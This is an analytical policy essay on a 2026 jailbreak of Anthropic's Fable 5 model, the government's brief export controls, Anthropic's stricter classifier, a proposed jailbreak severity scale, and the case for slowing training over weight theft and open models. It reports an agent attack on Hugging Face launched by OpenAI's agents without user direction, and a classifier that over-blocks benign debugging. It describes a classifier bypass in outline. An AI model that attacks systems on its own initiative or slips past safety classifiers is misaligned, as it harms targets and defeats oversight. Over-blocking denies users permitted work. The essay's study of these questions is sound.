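### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass added no risk beyond what other models already posed. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

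The argument is persuasive about the flaws Amazon reported, which were simple and already known, but it doesn't show what the same technique would have revealed in other code. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so if asking for a fix worked on code with simple flaws, it might also have worked on code with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find.

Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, and nobody has published evidence that it did. The decisive test would use flaws that weaker models miss, but neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published such a test.

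Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the centre that Kessler named as the government's assessor thought well of the safeguards that had alarmed other officials. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, published while the two sides were reconciling.

### Would the same standard stop every new model?

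Anthropic also argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied to everyone. The premise that no model can meet such a standard has good support. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard those prompts are to find, so safeguards can still be worth having, but a rule that allowed no jailbreaks at all would be impossible to satisfy. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) argues that such a rule might be incompatible with having useful frontier models.

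The government may not have been applying this rule. An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because none surpassed Mythos's level. Any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. That standard would have exempted GPT-5.5, but it would have applied to each company's next major model when it reached the same level.

In practice, releases continued. Fable 5 came back while Anthropic was still saying that someone would find more jailbreaks, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after rating its hacking ability Critical. Anthropic's warning was correct about a rule of zero jailbreaks, but the government did not go on to apply such a rule.

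The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Customers use these models over the internet and never receive the weights, and export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

### The repair and its price

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, as Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* reports.

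The technical fix was a stricter classifier. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, and many are "dual use", meaning both attackers and defenders make them.

| Kind of request | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
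| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The safety margin consists of the harmless and low-risk requests that the classifiers block anyway. Attackers try to make dangerous requests look innocent, and blocking the innocent requests that most resemble dangerous ones makes this harder. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model, and says Amazon's technique got no further than this margin.

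Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company gave no figure for the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the model was too restrictive.

Before the repair, Moussouris had written that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking the technique but seems to have been right about the effect on defenders. Anthropic lists fixing already identified flaws as a benign use, and that is essentially what Amazon's researchers had asked for. Moussouris later complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" in a post for Luta Security.

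If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63%. Anthropic says the little that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, though.

A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which had found the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user may get much the same answer. The fix may therefore have done more to end the dispute than to hinder attackers, at least for flaws as simple as those in Amazon's report.

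### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Governments and companies had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from 0, for findings that are merely informational, to 4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes:

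- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Raters add up the four scores to get a provisional level (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). If capability gain is zero, they stop there and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise they can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if no quick fix exists, for example, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. This rule prevents a company from arguing a bad score down afterwards, but a company that wanted a low result could still be lenient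 when scoring the four axes.

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how the axes combine. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would score high for capability gain. If the technique worked only on this flaw, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total, but raters could then raise the level because a new critical flaw in such common software is dangerous by itself. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, so it would drop to CJS-0 even if the technique were public and worked on the first try.

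Amazon's bypass would get the same rating if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. An official who suspected that the bypass would also expose harder flaws would score it as giving some capability gain, and its other scores would then count. The technique was very easy to use and soon became famous, so the rating could rise quickly. The scale would have helped the two sides see that they disagreed about capability gain, but they would still have needed the missing test to settle the disagreement.

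If the severity of jailbreaks is measured against current tools, one company's release of a capable model with poor safeguards lowers the severity rating of jailbreaks of every other company's models. That makes sense when deciding how urgently to fix a particular jailbreak. Over several years, though, it could produce the gradual build-up of risk that Wallace and colleagues warned about with open-weight models.

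### Criticism of the scale

The draft jailbreak scale resembles CVSS, which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone works no better than choosing at random. A severity score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system controls. The jailbreak scale has a similar gap, because a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems.

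Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies maintaining a scale for rating their own products, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit, did so. OWASP has a rival scoring system for AI flaws, and the article's author is a founding member of that project. The author therefore has an interest too, but that doesn't remove the AI companies' conflict of interest.

Anthropic was still calling its scale an early draft in November 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an alternative from outside the AI companies, had appeared in October. It gave eight open-weight systems the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak, then graded the answers for how far they legitimized the harm and how far they enabled it. These grades help in comparing systems, but not in deciding how urgently a government should respond to a new technique.

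### When a jailbreak is a good reason to wait

The controls lasted 18 days. In that time the government obtained a stricter classifier and several promises, including earlier access to powerful new models for testing and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. But the vetted defenders who had been using Mythos 5 lost access to it for at least two weeks, while attackers could still use every other model on the market. One official had suggested that the government would use the time to strengthen its systems, but officials haven't said publicly that it did.

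A jailbreak would be a much better reason for withdrawal if it were universal, or if it unlocked something dangerous that no other available model could do. Nobody has shown publicly that Amazon's technique meets either condition. Stronger techniques may come, since Britain's AI Security Institute developed a new method of attacking closed models, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, in February 2026 (CNAS, 2026). Even a severe jailbreak of a model on the company's servers would justify closing access only until the company repaired the safeguards, and wouldn't by itself justify slower training.

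Withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks could also make such jailbreaks harder to find out about. Amazon reported its finding to Anthropic promptly, as researchers are supposed to. If such a report can lead to a model's withdrawal within days, companies have a reason to invite fewer outsiders to test their models and to share less of what those outsiders find.

Members of both parties criticized the export-control bureau's approach at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the bureau making policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases, though he told the committee he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". In the meantime, he said, companies knew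 his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

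## Why would misuse be a reason to slow training, and not only release?

The public couldn't jailbreak Fable 5 while it was off the market in June 2026, but someone could still have stolen its weights. People who want to slow training because of misuse therefore have to rely mainly on the risk of theft. Most public calls for a slowdown are made for other reasons.

### What a jailbreak can justify

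The public can't jailbreak a model that its developer hasn't released. Employees and vetted partners could try, but there are few of them and the company can watch what they do. If the safeguards are too weak, the developer can finish training the model and delay its release until they improve. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count such a delay as slowing AI, because the models' abilities keep growing just as fast.

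Anthropic's two delays of November 2026 follow the same division. It postponed the general release of some models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It postponed training its next model so that it could improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend).

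A developer might decide that training a model would waste money because no safeguards will ever be good enough for it to sell the model. That business reason doesn't apply if the company wants the model for its own research.

### The argument from theft

The case for slower training needs four premises:

1. Once a model exists, someone can steal its weights, even if the company never releases it.
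2. The thief, or someone the thief passes the weights to, could use them to cause a catastrophe that existing models wouldn't make possible.
3. Protection good enough to stop the likely thieves takes longer to build than the model does.
4. Nobody can undo a leak.

If all four hold, the company should put off training until the protection is ready.

The first premise has good support. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in written testimony that US AI companies are vulnerable to network intrusions and insiders. The testimony was about protecting trade secrets from Chinese competitors, but the same kind of break-in could give a military or a terrorist group the model weights.

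Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, shows why the fourth premise is plausible. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. It was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The model's weights were public from the start, whereas a state might keep stolen weights to itself. A stolen copy can also become less dangerous over time if developers fix the software flaws it could exploit, though its biological knowledge would stay dangerous for longer.

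### Does protection take longer to build than the model?

Nobody has measured security and model capabilities on a common scale. By outside estimates, the leading developers' security improved little between 2025 and 2026, and the highest level is still years away. Models, meanwhile, are improving faster than before. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If these trends continue, the highest level of security will arrive after it is needed.

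AI also speeds up security work, though. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Claude is also helping the company replace outside suppliers' software with its own. A stronger model might do this work better, so delaying it could also weaken security. But the 18,000 issues also suggest that Anthropic's systems had many weaknesses while they already held valuable weights, and a model can't quickly supply the special buildings and tamper-resistant chips that the highest security level requires.

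A company could build the protection during training, since the finished weights exist only at the end of a run and the copies saved along the way are less capable. This is reasonable for measures that staff can add to a running system, such as stricter permissions. Waiting to secure the computers themselves is riskier, because an intruder who gets in early can wait for the finished model. Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and it makes sense to have those ready before the run starts.

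Another objection is that revenue from customers funds security, so a company that stops building new models will have less to spend on it. Scripps News quotes Amodei calling the delays "costly". But Anthropic can keep selling its existing models during a pause, and its November share sale raised $81 billion, so a six-week pause is unlikely to leave its security team short of money. A long pause could, especially at a smaller developer that depends on its next model to attract customers.

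### Waiting before anyone knows what the model can do

The second premise is harder to establish, partly because a state that steals the weights may gain little from them. Companies also often learn what a model can do only after training it, and may not be sure even then. When Anthropic strengthened Claude Opus 4's protections as a precaution, it said further testing might allow it to relax them, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*.

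Anthropic at least had a finished model to test. Before training, a company has only forecasts, so a rule that training must wait for matching security will sometimes delay a harmless model. Forecasts can also be badly wrong, as most experts' guesses about AI and virology were.

Before training a model, a company could assume it will be at least as dangerous as the current one. New models are sometimes worse at particular tasks, but this is a sensible starting point for a company whose models are already close to a threshold. The company could also test the model during training and stop when it crosses the threshold. By then there would be dangerous weights to steal, although the company could delete them if it were willing to lose the money it had spent on training.

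A developer could instead plan its protections one level ahead. Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without the detailed warning signs for ASL-4 that it had promised. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and said its current one did define the capability thresholds. It had disclosed the change in a marked-up document that few people were likely to read. Planning ahead was a good way to give security staff more time, but Anthropic dropped part of the plan before its first real test.

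### How much risk a delay removes

Suppose a company needs 24 months to build protection against the likely thieves, but could finish a dangerous model in 15. The weights would be exposed for nine months. If the chance of theft is 10% a year, then:

- With no delay, the chance of theft during those nine months is 1 − 0.9^0.75, or about 7.6%.
- With a six-week delay, the exposure falls to about seven and a half months and the chance to about 6.5%.
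- With a nine-month delay, the protection is ready when the model is.

The inputs are invented, but the example shows why a short delay can't reduce exposure much if the protection is far behind. It also assumes that security work continues at full speed. If that work slows during a six-week delay and the protection arrives six weeks late as well, the exposure is still nine months.

That is a serious worry about pauses, because deadlines motivate people. A company has no reason to hurry during a fixed-length pause that ends whether or not anyone has done the work, but it does have a reason if the delay lasts until the protection is ready.

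Anthropic's current delay has a target date, but Amodei says the company will extend it if security and safety haven't progressed enough by January, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Anthropic itself decides whether the progress is enough. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others.

Delaying the next model prevents the extra harm a thief could do with it, beyond what existing models already allow. That extra harm may be small for an ordinary upgrade and large for a model that crosses a new threshold. A delay doesn't protect models that already exist, such as Mythos 5, which someone could still steal.

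### What the open letters asked for

The best-known call to slow training came in March 2023, when Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause would not have covered other research or existing products, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The letter's main complaint was that companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The letter mentioned leaks only when it asked for watermarking systems that could help trace them, and its six-month minimum did not depend on how secure the weights were.

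Holden Karnofsky, who argued for if-then commitments in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, favoured delaying AI only while the necessary protections are unfinished. The delay could apply to development as well as release, so his approach can address the risk that a model is stolen before release, but it doesn't call for a general slowdown.

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they were asking for preparation for a slowdown that might become necessary. By one count, the signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

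The main reason the letter gives is that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control. It doesn't mention theft or misuse, but it says society may need time to "develop security measures", which could include protecting weights. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took the phrase to mean measures for containing the AI itself, and doubted that they would work on machines much smarter than people. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes his criticism and statements from signatories. One signatory, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, worried that new models arriving every couple of weeks would make both misuse and misaligned behaviour more damaging, and that work on preventing them would fall behind.

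Altman gave a reason closer to misuse when he said on a podcast that companies might have to slow development "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden" against new abilities, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Delaying release can also give society that time if defenders get early access, as they did with Mythos Preview. Slowing training helps further only if the finished model might get out anyway or another developer would soon match it.

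Some outsiders worry most about misuse. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the blogger Noah Smith says there is a substantial chance that viruses designed by AI will kill most people within a decade or two. He thinks a disturbed individual, a cult or an AI agent might release them, and suggests that slowing AI might allow time to improve security at biological laboratories. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, are mainly concerned with automated AI research, and recommend preparing to slow down but not slowing down yet.

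### Amodei's September essay

Amodei had already asked for binding rules in June 2026. The framework Anthropic proposed then included security requirements for weights and the power to block risky models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI, but gives two other reasons for slowing down: AI is increasingly building its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without any malicious user telling them to. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he is not asking companies to halt training.

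Later in the essay, he discusses theft as part of his proposed policy towards China. The Indian Express reports that he wants stronger protection against model theft, along with export controls on chips, so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. He thus sees better security as helping to make a slowdown feasible, whereas in the argument from theft, poor security is the reason to slow down. He addresses misuse in his plans for international agreements, which would start with narrow ones such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons.

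Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody had a good plan for the extra time. Models were then too weak for research on their alignment to teach much. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Even in 2023, developers could have used the time to improve weight security, since secure buildings and chips take years to develop however capable the models are. But companies could have started that work without pausing, and GPT-4 was probably too weak for its theft to lead to a catastrophe.

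### The five principles of November

In his November essay, Amodei writes that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them. He proposes five principles for legislation. The table follows the account of them in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and adds how each could affect theft and jailbreaks.

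| Principle | Theft of weights | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training, internal use and general release | Could reveal weak security before there are weights to steal | Could reveal weak safeguards before release |
| Compulsory tests and audits, with power to block training, internal use or release | Regulators could stop training at a badly protected company | Testers could attack the safeguards, and regulators could block release |
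| Independent evaluators with access similar to employees' | They could check whether staff follow security rules, but more people would have access | They could check whether safeguards work as the company claims |
| A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps improve its successor | Little effect, since the weights already exist | Little effect |
| Power to block training or deployment if safety and security don't match a model's abilities | Directly addresses it | Directly addresses them at release |

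The fifth principle would create a legal power based on the risk of theft. Nobody knows a model's abilities for certain before training, so regulators using this power would have to rely on the risk assessments that the first principle requires. thezvi supports such assessments but doubts that a law could stop a careless company from writing one that looks good on paper.

He also reports that companies haven't given embedded evaluators everything an employee can see, partly to protect their intellectual property. That may be self-serving, but it also makes sense for security, because RAND's higher security levels require that fewer people have access.

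The waiting period in the fourth principle is meant to keep people involved in AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it can still use a new model for security and safety work. Such a limit could slow training without making the weights any safer. A well-protected company might also meet the concern about theft without slowing down at all. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its base models predict text as a measure of pace. That measure doesn't show whether a company can protect its models from theft.

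### Are these calls self-interested?

Anthropic's June report on AI building AI also called for slowing or pausing frontier development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its stock market listing only days earlier. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that some readers called the September essay marketing for the same listing. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful also implies that it is valuable, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the November delays.

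Other critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would keep competitors out. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the September essay. China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance through "regulatory monopolies".

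The November proposals only partly fit that suspicion. They cover companies at or near the frontier, including Anthropic, but not most small developers. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he says obeying AI regulations shouldn't protect a company from being sued. A company trying to avoid competition or lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for either. But a company worth over a trillion dollars can afford audits and secure data centres more easily than one trying to catch up.

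The technology investor David Sacks has suggested relying on product liability instead, an idea discussed in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Amodei wants to keep liability but doesn't think it is enough. Liability seems particularly weak against theft. A court would have to decide how much blame a company deserves when a foreign intelligence service steals its model, and the damages after a pandemic could exceed anything the company could pay.

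A selfish motive wouldn't make the argument wrong. Outsiders can check parts of it without trusting Anthropic, since RAND and other outside specialists have judged frontier weights vulnerable to capable states. The danger a stolen model would pose is much harder to check, because the best evidence comes from the companies' own tests. Companies could exaggerate that danger more easily than any other part of the argument, and the exaggeration would matter more.

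Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The risk of theft supports a permanent ban only if adequate security is impossible. Some of RAND's experts thought this was impossible, at least against the most capable states. If they are right, a company that promised to wait for such security could never start training.

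## How much would a delay reduce the risk if others keep building?

A company that delays a model holds back only its own work. If another developer soon publishes the weights of an equally capable model, attackers get the same help a little later. The value of a delay therefore depends on the model's marginal risk, or what it adds to the tools attackers already have.

As long as only one company's model can do a dangerous task, withholding that model removes the danger completely. Once anyone can download another model that does the task, withholding the first one achieves nothing, even though the danger is as great as ever. A low marginal risk therefore means that this company can't make the world safer by waiting, but the world may still be unsafe.

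Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before the corrected Firefox browser reaches users. In an October 2026 test, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Because GLM-5.3's weights are already public, a company that postpones its next model can prevent only attacks that need a stronger model than GLM-5.3.

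### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which no model was clearly better. The average lag was four months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

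The length of the lag depends on how "clearly better" is defined. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated comparisons, which allow for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model has to have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

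The best-documented estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute. In July 2026 the institute put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the closed frontier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

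The lower end of that range comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks. AISI also didn't tune the open models for the tests, so they may be slightly better than these results indicate.

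Price narrows the gap for some attackers. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus may not always need the best model.

In October, Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own index of hacking ability. The two organisations used different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag has grown since July.

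An average can also hide large differences between tasks. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones only three months after the first model did, but it failed the hardest exploit-building problems. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the leap made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. None of these figures covers biology, where the feared death tolls are highest.

### A worked estimate

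The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that unguarded access to a new model carries a 1% chance of catastrophe per year. Let *p* be that chance, *D* the length of the delay in years, and *L* the number of years from the day the company would otherwise have released its model until an equivalent open model appears. If *p* is small, the delay avoids a risk of about *p* times the shorter of *D* and *L*.

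| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Delay by one developer | Equivalent open model appears after | Risk avoided, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 months | Never | 1.0 |
| 1% | 12 months | 4 months | 0.33 |
| 1% | 24 months | 4 months | 0.33 |
| 1% | 12 months | 7 months | 0.58 |
| 1% | 6 weeks | 4 months | 0.12 |
| 5% | 12 months | 4 months | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 12 months | 4 months | 0.03 |

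A delay reduces the risk only until a comparable open model is released. If that happens after four months, extending the delay from one year to two adds no benefit. A six-week delay like Anthropic's is shorter than any of the measured lags, so it would reduce the risk for its full length.

This cap does not apply if all developers delay, because the equivalent open model also arrives a year later. The full percentage point is then avoidable. But this requires every developer who publishes weights to take part, since the cap applies again if even one of them continues.

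The 1% figure applies to attackers with unguarded access, which they can get to a closed model only through theft or a jailbreak. If the chance of either happening on the day of release were one in five, the 0.33 points would shrink to about 0.07. Good safeguards therefore reduce the value of delaying a closed model, but they don't reduce the risk from the open model that follows, because people can remove its safeguards.

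### What the sum leaves out

The example assumes that rivals work independently, but they don't. In its position on open weights, Anthropic argues that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. If that is right, withholding a model also deprives rivals of the answers they would have learned from. The open equivalent might then take seven months to appear instead of four, and a one-year delay would avoid 0.58 points. Theft has the opposite effect, because a thief who publishes the unreleased model's weights reduces *L* to almost nothing.

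The sum also leaves out the benefits lost during a delay, such as help for a hospital's security staff or a vaccine researcher. Part of that loss, like the gain from delay, stops once the open model appears, because defenders can use it too. But the company goes without the new model's revenue for the whole year. A long delay by one developer can therefore be expensive for the company without doing much for anyone else.

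The earlier calculation's largest omission is what happens after the delay. Waiting only postpones the 1% yearly risk unless somebody uses the time to reduce it. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 1% adds up to 9.6%. If defenders used the four months to bring the yearly risk down to 0.9%, the ten-year total would fall to 8.6%, a reduction of about 0.9 points and nearly three times what the delay avoids directly. The numbers in both calculations are invented, but this one shows why many people who favour delay care more about what defenders do with the time than about its exact length.

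### The dispute over open weights

If open models limit how much a delay can reduce risk, restricting them looks like the obvious way to make a delay more effective. American officials began to consider this in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the performance of American models at a fraction of the cost. The administration weighed measures including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

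Technology companies answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, and by 2 August there were 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The 235 included Google and OpenAI, which offer most of their best models only through their own services.

The companies accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses in a model they can inspect. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since those models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They want protections to address demonstrated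 harms.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop the people he worries about, such as terrorists, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate US companies. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

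He disagrees with the letter mainly about who gains from wide access. He fears that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The companies base their case mostly on software, which is easier to repair, so he could be right about biology and they could be right about software.

Even in software, specialists disagree. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. The programmer antirez thinks open weights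 are the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier company, as the attack on Hugging Face did, while staff are testing a new model.

Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for a product that its maker can withdraw, but much harder to defend for model weights, because the harm may come after millions of downloads. Still, most open models so far have done no catastrophic harm, and a ban would have deprived many businesses and researchers of a useful tool. Testing before release is the obvious compromise. The companies also call for rigorous testing in their letter, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether tests should be compulsory and whether a bad result should stop a release.

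The commercial interests are clear, but they don't settle the matter. Chip and cloud companies benefit when customers run their own models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

### What Washington has done

In August the White House showed AI companies a framework for voluntary testing before release. It covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that open models are exempt. Officials could still review them later if their abilities improve sharply.

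The exemption does little harm while American open models are well behind. If they catch up, the government would be reviewing models that companies can withdraw but not open models, which nobody can withdraw.

By November the administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI but had not restricted the models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Disclosure might embarrass a company such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, but it wouldn't affect someone planning an attack. It would lengthen the lag only if losing American customers left Chinese developers with less money for research.

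### The race with China, in both directions

The best open models are mostly Chinese, so the four-month lag is also a rough measure of America's lead. If every American developer stopped for a year and Chinese developers kept their pace, China would be well ahead by the end. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or to repress its own people. He adds that the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the army, so nobody could rule it out by counting published models.

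It is less certain that Chinese developers could keep their pace. They need advanced chips, and Anthropic argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

Chinese companies have been able to rent computing power abroad that they can't buy at home. New American rules in November require overseas data centres that serve companies in China and some other countries to identify who is using them, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rules also require additional licences for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where the risk of diversion is higher than normal. If such controls work,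 they lengthen the lag and make an American delay safer and more useful, but they can't do much about a model that already exists and runs on a handful of chips.

The race argument can also support delay. If a developer trains a model quickly but protects its weights poorly, a rival could steal them and erase in a day a lead that took months to build.

In an invented example, a developer has a four-month lead and spends six weeks of it on security. If a theft would erase the whole lead, the pause saves more time than it uses only if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 37.5 percentage points (1.5 ÷ 4), which is a lot to expect from six weeks of work. But if the new protection also guards the next two models, and each theft would erase four months of lead, a cut of more than 12.5 points per model is enough. Lasting security is therefore worth some lost time even to someone who cares only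 about winning, though a developer that can improve security without pausing should do that first.

Neither direction of the argument has much bearing on terrorism. A country can win the race and still face an attacker who downloads a slightly older model. That danger is much the same whichever country published the weights.

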